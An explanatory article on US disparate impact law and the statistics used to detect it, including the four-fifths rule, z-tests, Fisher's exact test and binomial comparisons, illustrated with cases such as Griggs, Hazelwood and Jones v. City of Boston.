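# Disparate impact in human and algorithmic selection, and the statistical tests used to detect it

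## What disparate impact is and how it is proved

Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect of a neutral rule on a protected group, whatever the intent behind the rule. A neutral rule, such as a minimum height, a diploma requirement or a credit score cutoff, does not mention the group. A protected group shares a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, those traits are race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The concept developed in American employment law, and people who build or audit automated screening tools now use it too.

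The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a short briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a stockroom employer that hires only people who are at least six feet tall. The rule applies to everyone, but it excludes far more women than men. The employer may argue that workers have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants may answer that workers could use a step stool. Whether the height rule has a disparate impact depends on which argument prevails. No one has to show that the employer wanted fewer women.

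Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating a person differently because of group membership. It would be disparate treatment if the same employer met a man and a woman, both six feet tall, and rejected the woman because of her sex. Title VII allows damages for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact, and business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination. The wording of a rule doesn't always show which kind of case it is. A lender who refuses mortgages in certain neighborhoods to avoid minority borrowers is discriminating intentionally, even if the rule mentions only addresses. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give this practice, known as redlining, as an example of intentional discrimination that an analysis can miss if it treats the address as a legitimate factor.

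A difference in outcomes does not by itself prove disparate impact. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other workers were mostly white. According to FindLaw's summary, the trial court found that the company filled many cannery jobs through an agreement with a predominantly nonwhite union, which explained the disparity without any screening rule. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not make their case just by comparing the racial makeup of the two groups, because they had to identify a specific practice and show that it produced the disparity. Title VII also expressly provides that employers need not give preferential treatment to correct an imbalance in their workforce.

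Lawyers often use "disparate impact" to mean the unequal effect alone, whether or not the rule is justified, and the statute uses the phrase the same way. Calling the unequal effect an "adverse effect" reduces confusion and leaves "disparate impact" to mean an adverse effect without adequate justification.

### *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

The doctrine dates from a Supreme Court decision of March 8, 1971, involving Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina. For years the company had confined its Black employees to one department, Labor. The best-paid jobs there paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four all-white departments (Brooks, 2022). In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for initial placement in any department except Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring the diploma for transfers out of Labor, and it added intelligence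 tests.

*Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (Garrow, 2014) follows the case from there. Thirteen Black laborers sued in October 1966. Company officials had already told federal investigators that for ten years they had based promotions on test results, not race, a claim the investigators judged "completely false." The trial judge nevertheless found the diploma and test requirements reasonable, and held that the Act did not cover the present effects of past discrimination. In January 1970 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold both requirements. The dissenter, Simon Sobeloff, thought the company had utterly failed to establish that its requirements measured anyone's ability to do the jobs. He also pointed out that white workers had faced looser criteria in earlier years.

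Before the Supreme Court, Duke Power's lawyer argued that a legitimate business purpose was enough to make a practice lawful, even if its effect was to favor whites. Jack Greenberg, who represented the workers, did not object to testing itself. He said that if his clients had failed a validated test, and failing it indicated that they could not do the job, "we would not be here today." Greenberg had to concede something like this because Title VII expressly permits professionally developed ability tests, so long as the employer does not design, intend or use them to discriminate. The workers' case relied heavily on the word "use."

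The Court ruled for the workers without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion noted that the requirements had made a "markedly disproportionate" number of Black employees ineligible, and that these workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. The requirements violated Title VII because the company could not show that a diploma or a test score was related to performance in the jobs that required them. Burger wrote that the law covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation," and that good intentions do not excuse a practice that holds back minority workers without measuring their ability to do the job.

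Burger set intent aside because he read the statute as Congress's attempt to address the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. A capable worker loses the same promotion to an irrelevant diploma rule whether the manager who adopted it was hostile, careless or mistaken about the value of schooling.

*Griggs* made intent irrelevant, although the record gave plenty of reason to suspect discriminatory intent. Garrow reports that when the justices met in private, Burger said he would have had no problem ruling for the company if there had been no history of discrimination. The opinion partly reflects that view, since it condemns neutral practices that "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination. But its central rule does not require such a history. If a practice excludes Black workers and the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance, the practice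 is unlawful. Some critics later complained that Duke Power was too unusual a company to be the basis for a general rule.

### The three steps of a claim

Congress added the disparate impact doctrine to Title VII in 1991 as section 703(k), which is codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. The burden of proof shifts back and forth between the two sides.

The plaintiff must show that a particular practice of the employer adversely affects a protected group. If an employer combines several elements, such as a test, an interview and a background check, the plaintiff must show the effect of each element they challenge. If the elements cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The evidence is usually a comparison of selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the employer selects. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that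 US agencies have long used, a group's selection rate calls for scrutiny if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

**The employer's proof.** The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." The statute defines neither phrase. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court had required the employer only to produce some evidence of a business reason, which the plaintiff then had to disprove. The 1991 Act moved the burden of persuasion to the employer. An employer that shows the practice did not cause the disparity does not have to justify it. How demanding "business necessity" should be is disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, would accept any practice that rationally serves a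 valid business purpose, which is close to what Duke Power's lawyer asked for in 1970. However, the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that no agency can repeal the statutory framework.

**The less discriminatory alternative.** Even a job-related practice can be unlawful if the plaintiff identifies an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose as well and produce a smaller gap, and the employer refuses to adopt it. In the stockroom example, the step stools are the alternative. Section 703(k) refers courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision, for the meaning of "alternative employment practice." *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, quotes the older standard, which let the plaintiff point to other tests or selection devices that would "also serve the employer's legitimate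 interest" without a similarly undesirable effect.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that a statistical test establishes whether an employer has something to justify, not whether discrimination occurred, though people outside the law often take it as proof of discrimination. Enforcement under the 1978 federal guidelines followed the same sequence. The agencies asked for a study of a test's validity (the degree to which it predicts or represents job performance) only if the test had an adverse effect. Under this doctrine, an employer whose test produces unequal selection rates must therefore justify it even if the test is excellent, and may well be able to, while a worthless test with equal selection rates needs no justification.

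### What a selection record contains

Five elements are enough to describe almost any selection, whether an employer, a bank or a computer program makes it. The table gives each element a letter and shows what it is for a company that screens job applications with software and for a bank that decides on personal loans.

| | Meaning | Hiring | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | The person's group | Race or sex of the applicant | Race or sex of the applicant |
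| X | The information the selector sees | Résumé, questionnaire answers, the software's score | Income, debts, credit history |
| A | True ability, which nobody sees | How well the applicant would do this job | How likely the applicant would be to repay this loan |
| D | The decision: 1 for selected, 0 for not | Hired or rejected | Approved or refused |
| Y | Later performance | Quality of work after a year | Repaid or defaulted |

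The hiring column matches a situation that worries Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency that enforces Title VII. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows argues that the same question applies to a machine-scored résumé as to any older screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" In the notation, the question is how closely the score, which is part of X, follows A.

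The lending column follows an example from Jung and colleagues, who use different letters: c for the group, x for the information, a for the action and r for the outcome. They have no letter for unseen ability. Instead, they use x and c to estimate the chance that a given outcome would follow an action, such as repayment if the bank makes the loan. This estimate can stand in for A, but its accuracy is limited by the information used to calculate it.

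Y is not the same as A, either. A borrower who was likely to repay may lose a job and default, and a supervisor may misjudge good work. Y is also missing for most people of interest, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and the company never sees the work of someone it rejected.

With these letters the difference between the two kinds of discrimination becomes fairly exact. Suppose a selector follows a fixed rule. If the decision can change when G changes while everything in X stays the same, the rule itself treats people differently by group. A neutral rule depends on X alone. Write d(x) for the decision that such a rule gives to a person with information x. The selection rate of group g is then

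P(D = 1 | G = g) = Σ d(x) · P(X = x | G = g),

where the sum runs over every possible value of x. The term d(x) is identical for all groups, so any gap in selection rates has to come from the other term, the distribution of X within each group. A diploma rule is the plainest case. If 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another have diplomas, then 60 percent and 30 percent are the rates at which the two groups qualify, and the person applying the rule need not know anyone's race. The formula has no place for motive. A selector who picked the rule because of its effect on one group would produce exactly the same rates as one who never thought about it.

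### Three questions that people confuse

*Are the selection rates unequal?* Answering this takes only G and D, counted over a suitable set of people.

*Would ability-only selection have made selection rates unequal?* Ability-only selection applies the same ability cutoff, t, to everyone and considers nothing else, so group g's selection rate would be P(A ≥ t | G = g), where A is ability. This rate can't be read from the records because they don't include A.

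To judge whether the rule is justified, we ask whether d(X) selects people with higher A well enough for the purpose, and whether another rule would do as well with a smaller gap.

These questions can have different answers. A lottery gives each group the same chance of selection whatever the distribution of ability, but it measures nothing about the candidates. A test that predicts job performance imperfectly can select two equally able groups at different rates because one has had less practice at tests, whereas selection on ability alone would give equal rates. The employer may still win in court if the test is job-related and no one can offer a better alternative. When two groups differ in ability, an irrelevant diploma rule can produce the same gap as selection on ability alone but select the wrong individuals.

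Section 703(k) deals with unequal selection rates and with justification, but it does not separately require anyone to work out what selection by ability alone would have produced. People on both sides of an argument often make unstated assumptions about that comparison. Those who treat a gap in selection rates as proof of an unfair rule usually assume that ability has the same distribution in every group. Others reply that the rule must be fair because the groups differ in ability, but this assumes that the rule tracks ability, which Duke Power could not show for its diploma requirement.

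## Measuring a gap in selection rates

If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30 and 20 percent. Even a fair lottery would seldom give two groups exactly equal rates, so an analyst needs to know how large the gap is and whether chance could easily have produced it. The four-fifths rule measures only the size of the gap. Courts have come to rely more on significance tests, which assess whether chance could explain it.

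### The four-fifths rule

*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the rule to a panel of 32 professionals who framed it in 1971 for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, which published its guidelines on selection procedures in October 1972. Federal agencies disagreed about employment tests throughout those years, and by the end of 1976 they had two different sets of guidelines. On August 25, 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies replaced both sets with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal officials now plan to repeal the Uniform Guidelines.

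Under the Guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact," and a rate above that generally will not (EEOC, 2024). The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a commentary on the Guidelines, explains the calculation, which divides every other group's selection rate by the highest group's. The result is the impact ratio. If an employer hires 60 percent of white applicants, 45 percent of American Indians, 48 percent of Hispanics and 51 percent of Black applicants, the impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, respectively. Only the ratio for American Indians is below four-fifths. The agencies expect this calculation for groups that make up at least 2 percent of the local labor force or of the employer's own workforce.

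The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms," or if the employer has discouraged members of the group from applying. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) explains that without the second exception, an employer could escape scrutiny through its own discrimination, because people who think an application is futile don't apply and so are never counted among the rejected. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruiting campaign has brought in an unusual set of minority or female candidates. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere. If an employer kept no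 records and has fewer members of the group than the relevant labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

The agencies meant the rule as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. They said it was not a legal definition of discrimination and did not mean they would tolerate "up to 20% discrimination." Software vendors have nevertheless taken it for a legal standard, and some developers use the ratio as a target when training models.

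The impact ratio does not depend on how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms. Firm 1 hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and Firm 2 hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold. But if Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have broken the four-fifths rule in the other direction.

Selection rates often violate the four-fifths rule by chance alone. If every applicant, man or woman, has a 25 percent chance of selection, and there are 10 applicants of each sex, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 78 percent of the time. With 100 of each, this happens more than a third of the time, and with 1,000 of each, less than 1 percent of the time. The rule can also miss real differences. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that large errors of both kinds are possible,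 and *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* gave a way to compute their exact probabilities when the employer has fixed the number of selections in advance.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned promotions that a bank's supervisors had decided by personal judgment. In a part of the opinion that only some of the justices joined, Sandra Day O'Connor noted that critics had attacked the four-fifths standard on technical grounds and that it had given courts no more than a rule of thumb. She did not replace it with another number, noting that the Court had never suggested that any particular number of standard deviations decides whether a plaintiff has made out an initial case. She thought judges should continue to assess disparities case by case.

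### The two-sample z-test

The most common significance test assumes that the groups have the same chance of selection, then measures how surprising the observed gap would be if that were true.

Suppose the employer selects s₁ of n₁ applicants from group 1 and s₂ of n₂ from group 2. The observed selection rates are r₁ = s₁/n₁ and r₂ = s₂/n₂. The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same underlying probability of selection, q:

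P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2) = q.

Each decision equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q). If the decisions are independent, the average of n₁ of them has variance q(1 − q)/n₁. The variance of the gap r₁ − r₂ is the sum of the variances of the two rates, q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Nobody knows q. Under the null hypothesis, though, both groups provide evidence about the same number, so the best estimate combines them into a pooled rate, r = (s₁ + s₂)/(n₁ + n₂). Putting r in place of q, taking the square root and dividing the gap by the result gives

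z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ].

Statisticians call the denominator the standard error, while courts usually call it the standard deviation. If the null hypothesis is true and both groups are fairly large, z approximately follows a normal curve centered on zero and lies more than 1.96 from zero, in either direction, about 5 percent of the time. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. Analysts usually call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

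For Raghavan and Kim's Firm 1, the pooled rate is 50/200, or 0.25. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.02), about 0.061, and z is 0.10/0.061, or 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and for a second pair of rates.

| Men selected | Women selected | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 20% | 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
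| 30% | 20% | 1,000 | 0.67 | 5.2 | 0.0000002 |
| 95% | 90% | 1,000 | 0.95 | 4.2 | 0.00002 |

In the first three rows, the ratio stays the same while z grows with the square root of the number of applicants. Raghavan and Kim are right that the disparity means more at Firm 1 than at Firm 2, but even Firm 1's z is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. At these rates, reaching the threshold would take about 145 applicants in each group. The last row easily passes the four-fifths rule, but chance would almost never produce such a gap if both groups had the same probability of selection.

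Morgan (2010), in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, gives an example just past the threshold, in which an employer selects 35 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for a customer service job, and z is 2.38. Morgan recommends a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction, because Title VII protects men as well as women. A one-sided test is better at finding discrimination against the group the analyst has in mind, but it cannot detect a gap in the other direction.

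### Fisher's exact test

The normal curve is an approximation, and it can be a poor one when there are few applicants. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead.

Take 10 men and 10 women who apply for 9 jobs. If sex makes no difference, every set of 9 applicants is equally likely to be the set that gets hired, and there are 167,960 such sets. More generally, if s people get jobs, the probability that exactly k of them come from group 2 is

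P(k) = C(n₂, k) · C(n₁, s − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Suppose the employer hires 7 men and 2 women. Of the possible sets, 5,400 contain two women, 450 contain one and 10 contain none, which makes 5,860 sets, or 3.5 percent of the total. Adding the equally lopsided outcomes in women's favor doubles this to 7.0 percent. So the p-value is 0.070, and the gap is not significant at the 5 percent level. The z-test on the same figures gives z = 2.2 and a p-value of 0.025, which is.

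The exact test and the z-test give different results because the number of women hired has to be a whole number. Had the employer hired one woman and eight men, the exact p-value would have dropped from 0.070 to 0.005, and no value in between is possible. An analyst who applies a 5 percent threshold to these 9 jobs will therefore get a false positive only about 0.5 percent of the time, so the exact test is much stricter than the threshold implies. The mid-p correction, which counts only half the probability of the outcome that occurred, makes the test less strict and gives a p-value of 0.038 here. Morgan expected the uncorrected test to produce the fewest false positives in most situations and enforcement agencies to keep using it. The exact test and the z-test converge as the samples grow.

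Raghavan and Kim's Firm 2 had ten applicants of each sex and hired 3 men and 2 women, the most even split possible for five jobs. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1.

The calculation treats the number of applicants from each group and the total number of people selected as fixed, which statisticians call the assumption of fixed margins. The assumption suits an employer with nine vacancies to fill better than it suits a test with a preset passing score, where nobody knows in advance how many people will pass. When the passing score is preset, some of the specialists Morgan cites prefer a model in which each group's number of passes can vary independently. The Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors used Fisher's test when there were fewer than 30 people in the sample and fewer than 5 in each subgroup, and mostly relied on the z-test otherwise. It is best to choose the method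 before seeing the results, because in the example of the 9 jobs, someone choosing afterward could report either answer.

### Selection rates or rejection rates

A gap can look larger or smaller depending on whether selection rates or rejection rates are compared. In the last row of the table, 95 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass, so women pass at 0.95 times the rate of men. But 10 percent of women fail and only 5 percent of men do, so women fail at twice the rate. For the first pair of rates, the gap looks smaller when rejections are compared. Selection rates of 20 and 30 percent give an impact ratio of 0.67, but the corresponding rejection rates are 80 and 70 percent, so the first is only 1.14 times the second.

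This choice does not affect the z-test's conclusion. Counting rejections reverses the sign of the gap, but its size and the product r(1 − r) stay the same. The odds ratio is similarly stable. Women's odds of passing are 90 to 10, or 9, and men's are 95 to 5, or 19, so the ratio is 0.47. Using the odds of failing inverts it.

Because the four-fifths rule uses the ratio of selection rates, it is especially lenient when nearly everyone is selected. If the most selected group has a rate of 95 percent, another group breaks the rule only when its rate falls below 76 percent, and by then its members are rejected almost five times as often. If the top rate is 2 percent, a rate just below 1.6 percent breaks the rule. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a process that selects 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants breaks the rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while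 one that selects 90 and 73 percent passes with a gap of 17 points.

The agencies saw this difficulty early. In one of their illustrations, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.94. The EEOC said the agencies would still treat the policy as having an adverse impact, because the figures came from a large national sample and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

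The choice between comparing pass rates and comparing failure rates was also central to *Jones v. City of Boston*. The Boston Police Department tested officers' hair for drugs every year, and ten Black plaintiffs challenged the program, most of them officers it had fired after a positive test for cocaine. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive, about 1.3 percent, against 30 of 10,835 tests on white officers and cadets, just under 0.3 percent. The Black positive rate was almost five times the white rate, but the Black pass rate was 99 percent of the white rate. Califano and Kappelman (2012) reported that the trial judge refused to compare failure rates because he thought doing so "eludes the point of the Four-Fifths Rule." They advised employers that looking at the same data from a different perspective may produce a better result.

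Two years later, the First Circuit reversed that part of the ruling in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), using a hypothetical to explain why. Suppose a department has 500 Black and 1,200 white officers, and 90 Black officers but no white officers lose their jobs under a new policy. Since 82 percent of the Black officers keep their jobs, the policy satisfies the four-fifths rule. Comparing firing rates would flag the policy, but it would also flag a department that fired one Black officer and nobody else. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, grant that the rule is intuitive and direct but find many ambiguities in its definition and use.

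Neither ratio fits a tool that only gives scores. Employers who interview candidates in order of score, or weigh the score alongside other factors, have no single passing rate to compare. Even when an employer uses a cutoff, the ratio can depend heavily on where the cutoff is set. Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm could choose a cutoff that equalizes the passing rates while the ranking above it still favors one group.

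### Other measures of size

A gap has practical significance, roughly, if it is large enough to matter. One way to judge this is to count how many more women the employer would have selected at the pooled rate. It would have selected n₂r women, so the shortfall is n₂r − s₂. At Firm 1 that is 25 − 20, or 5 women. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same rates, it is 50, and with the 95 and 90 percent passing rates, it is 25. This calculation holds the total number of selections constant, so each additional woman selected means one fewer man. If Firm 1 could have selected more people, it would have needed to hire 10 more women to match the men's rate.

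Dividing the shortfall by its standard error gives z, which at Firm 1 is 5 divided by about 3.1. But a number of people is easier to interpret than a number of standard errors. In Boston, the pooled rate would have produced about 24 positive tests among Black officers and cadets over eight years, and there were 55. How much the 31 additional positive tests matter depends on their consequences, which in this case were dismissal or a 45-day unpaid suspension with treatment for drug abuse. The First Circuit judged that such a practice has more practical impact on each employee than one component of a promotion test would, even if the numbers were the same.

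Another check is whether one different decision would reverse the result. The EEOC describes an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher, at 20 percent against 18.75. The agencies generally think it inappropriate to demand a validity study on such evidence unless the lower rate persists over time. People sometimes put this check under practical significance too, but it measures how fragile the evidence is, and even a large gap can depend on one hire.

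### What a significant result rejects

A significant z-test or Fisher's test rejects the hypothesis that the two groups had equal probabilities of selection, but it does not show why the probabilities differed.

In the Boston case, for example, the plaintiffs argued that the hair test gave false positives because cocaine from the environment binds more readily to hair with more melanin. The department's experts replied that the racial difference in positive results was about the same in urine and blood tests. The yearly counts could not show which side was right, and the court did not use them to decide that. It treated the test's accuracy as a question for the department's business necessity defense.

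Even so, courts use the statistics as a step toward causation. O'Connor wrote in *Watson* that a plaintiff must offer evidence "of a kind and degree sufficient to show" that the practice caused the exclusion. Once the plaintiff has isolated the practice, a gap too large to attribute to chance supports the inference that the practice caused it. But the gap can't rule out explanations that the comparison didn't account for, such as an age difference between the groups. An outside brief raised that possibility in the Boston case, but the department's own experts did not pursue it.

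The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups' selection probabilities are equal. People often misread it as the probability that they are equal, which also depends on what else is known about the employer and the practice. Morgan, for example, says that a result below 0.05 means there is a 95 percent probability that the finding did not occur by chance alone. With a 5 percent threshold, about one in twenty comparisons will cross the line even when the probabilities are equal, which matters when an analyst tests many positions at once.

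The tests also assume that results are independent. Boston's 15,057 results were not, because the city tested many of the same people year after year. The department's experts had calculated a gap of 7.14 standard deviations for all eight years together, though only three of the individual years exceeded 1.96. Pooling the years is legitimate in principle, since a small imbalance that persists becomes harder to attribute to chance. With a fair coin, for example, thirty tails in forty flips is much less likely than three in four. But repeated tests on the same officers carry less information than tests on new ones. The department raised this problem only in a vague footnote, and the court declined to consider it. The 7.14 is probably best read as strong evidence of a difference, without much weight on the exact figure.

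### Small and very large samples

A nonsignificant result does not establish that the groups had equal chances. Suppose the true probabilities of selection are 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women. With 10 applicants of each sex, the z-test would detect a significant gap only about 6 percent of the time. The chance rises to about 37 percent with 100 of each and to more than 99 percent with 1,000 of each. This chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power. For 80 percent power, an analyst would need about 290 applicants in each group, more than many employers see for one job. The agencies preferred the four-fifths rule because significance tests can have low power. The EEOC pointed out that such a test is likely to miss even a large real difference when the employer selects few people.

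Power also depends on how selective the process is. The term r(1 − r) is largest when half the applicants succeed and shrinks toward zero as the share who succeed approaches none or all. By the formula for z, a 5-percentage-point gap becomes significant with about 80 people per group when the observed rates are 0.1 and 5.1 percent, but requires about 770 per group when they are 50 and 55 percent.

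With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The First Circuit gave the example of a coin that lands on tails in 50.1 percent of a million flips. That result is two standard errors from an even split, but it is only one extra tail per thousand flips. Automated screening can quickly produce samples large enough for this to happen. If a program advances 30 percent of 100,000 men and 29.5 percent of 100,000 women, z is 2.4 and the impact ratio is 0.98. Raghavan and Kim observe that a significant result in a sample this large may reflect small, idiosyncratic biases that do not warrant legal action.

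### Statistical or practical significance

Judges disagree about whether a plaintiff who has shown a statistically significant gap must also show that it is large. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found no disparate impact where the difference was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude." The First Circuit rejected a size requirement in the Boston case, holding that a plaintiff with sound evidence of statistical significance need not also show practical significance.

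The First Circuit declined to require practical significance because nobody could define it in a way that judges could apply predictably. The four-fifths rule was the only candidate, and its results were too arbitrary. The court still took the arguments for the requirement seriously. The Guidelines themselves refer to practical significance. A gap that nobody could notice without detailed statistics is unlikely to conceal intentional discrimination, which the doctrine exists partly to expose. And when a gap is already tiny, it's hard to be confident that a different practice would reduce it.

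*The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) criticizes the court's decision and argues for requiring practical significance. *Formal Statistical Analysis of the Data in Disparate Impact Cases* (Gastwirth and Miao, 2009) is closer to the court's position on the four-fifths rule. It analyzes the data from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a dispute over firefighters' promotion exams that 64 percent of white candidates and 37.5 percent of Black and Hispanic candidates passed, and concludes that formal tests support sounder inferences than the four-fifths rule.

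The court was right about the rule, but its objection to setting a cutoff for the size of a gap also applies partly to significance. The 5 percent threshold is also a convention, which the court accepted because the department had not challenged it. If courts consider only significance, an employer's legal exposure depends heavily on how many people it tests. An exam that 95 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass gives z = 4.2 with 1,000 candidates of each sex but only 1.3 with 100. The large employer would have to justify an exam that the small one could keep without explanation, although women face the same disadvantage at both. Reporting the gap in percentage points, the number of people affected and the p-value together would at least show these facts separately. According to Raghavan and Kim, most courts already weigh size and significance together without a fixed formula.

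The First Circuit thought the rest of the lawsuit would screen out most trivial gaps. Its example of a gap that might not deserve liability, between promotion rates of 9.1 and 9.9 percent, would be statistically significant only with more than 10,000 candidates in each group. If a plaintiff had that much data and the employer justified the practice, the plaintiff would have to show, with equal statistical confidence, that an alternative would produce a smaller gap, which is very difficult when the original gap is less than one percentage point.

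## Choosing the pool and the level of comparison

The pool is the group of people in the denominator of a selection rate. The examples so far have mostly used an employer's applicants, but an analyst could count only the qualified applicants, or everyone nearby who could do the work. The analyst must also decide whether to examine jobs, departments and stages of selection separately or combine them. The choice of pool and the level of comparison can each make a large gap in selection rates disappear.

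### Applicants, qualified people or the local labor market

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a suburban district near St. Louis of intentionally discriminating against Black teachers. The trial court compared the district's teachers with its pupils, found that few of either were Black, and ruled for the district. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that comparison and said the district's teachers should be compared with qualified public school teachers in the relevant labor market. The general population can be a reasonable pool for a job like truck driving, because many people have the skill or can readily acquire it, but not for a job that requires special qualifications.

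The Court also said that figures on actual applicants would be "very relevant." These figures describe the people the employer decided about, while a census includes many who never wanted the job. But the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could tell from the record how many of Hazelwood's applicants were Black.

Applicant figures also have a weakness, because the employer influences who applies. Hazelwood had recruited at mostly white colleges. It never visited the predominantly Black four-year college in nearby St. Louis, and it visited Missouri's only other one briefly, without interviewing anyone.

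Suppose 100 white and 50 Black people can do a job and want it, but 40 of the Black people expect to be rejected and don't apply. The employer hires 20 of the 100 white applicants and 2 of the 10 Black applicants, so both selection rates are 20 percent and the impact ratio is 1. But Black people make up a third of those who could do the work and only 9 percent of those hired. Now suppose a recruiting drive persuades the other 40 to apply, and the employer hires 5 of them. The Black share of hires rises to 26 percent, but the Black selection rate falls to 14 percent and the impact ratio to 0.7. The employer now fails the four-fifths rule, even though it hired more Black workers. This is why the federal guidelines make exceptions for discouraged applicants and for unusual recruiting campaigns.

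Limiting the pool to qualified people can also hide a rule's effect if the challenged rule defines who is qualified. In *Griggs*, comparing only Black and white workers with diplomas would not have measured the effect of the diploma requirement.

### The binomial test in *Hazelwood*

When an analyst has hiring totals but no applicant records, the z-test for two selection rates is unavailable. The binomial test compares the hires with the makeup of an outside pool instead. If race plays no part and the pool is large, each hire resembles a random draw that produces a Black teacher with probability p, the Black share of the pool. Among n hires, the expected number of Black teachers is np, and the standard deviation is

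√[ n · p · (1 − p) ].

The U.S. Supreme Court had used this method earlier in 1977, in *Castaneda v. Partida*, a case about grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1 percent of the population was Mexican American. Officials had summoned 870 people over 11 years. Random drawing would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, but the actual number was 339. The standard deviation was about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that, as a general rule for large samples, a social scientist would doubt that the drawing was random if the difference between the expected and actual numbers "is greater than two or three standard deviations."

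Chief Justice Burger objected in dissent that the pool should have been people eligible to serve, since Texas required grand jurors to be literate in English. The majority tried a narrower pool, adults over 25 with some schooling, of whom 65 percent were Mexican American. The formula above still gives a shortfall of 16 standard deviations. So the choice of pool made no practical difference in *Castaneda*, though it did in *Hazelwood*.

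Hazelwood hired 405 teachers in the two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers, and 15 of them were Black. The government wanted to compare them with teachers in St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis, 15.4 percent of whom were Black. Hazelwood wanted to leave out the city, whose schools were trying to keep their teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 percent. The table also includes 10 percent, which Justice John Paul Stevens gave in his dissent as the Black share of the faculty in some other districts in the county.

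| Black share of the pool | Expected Black hires | Actual | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 23.1 | 15 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 40.5 | 15 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 15.4% | 62.4 | 15 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The top and bottom rows match the opinion, which put the shortfalls at less than two and more than six standard deviations. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the Court that what hiring figures prove "obviously depends upon the figures to which they are compared." The Court sent the case back to the trial court to choose the labor market. It suggested that the trial court consider how much the city's recruiting had drawn away teachers who might otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in the suburbs.

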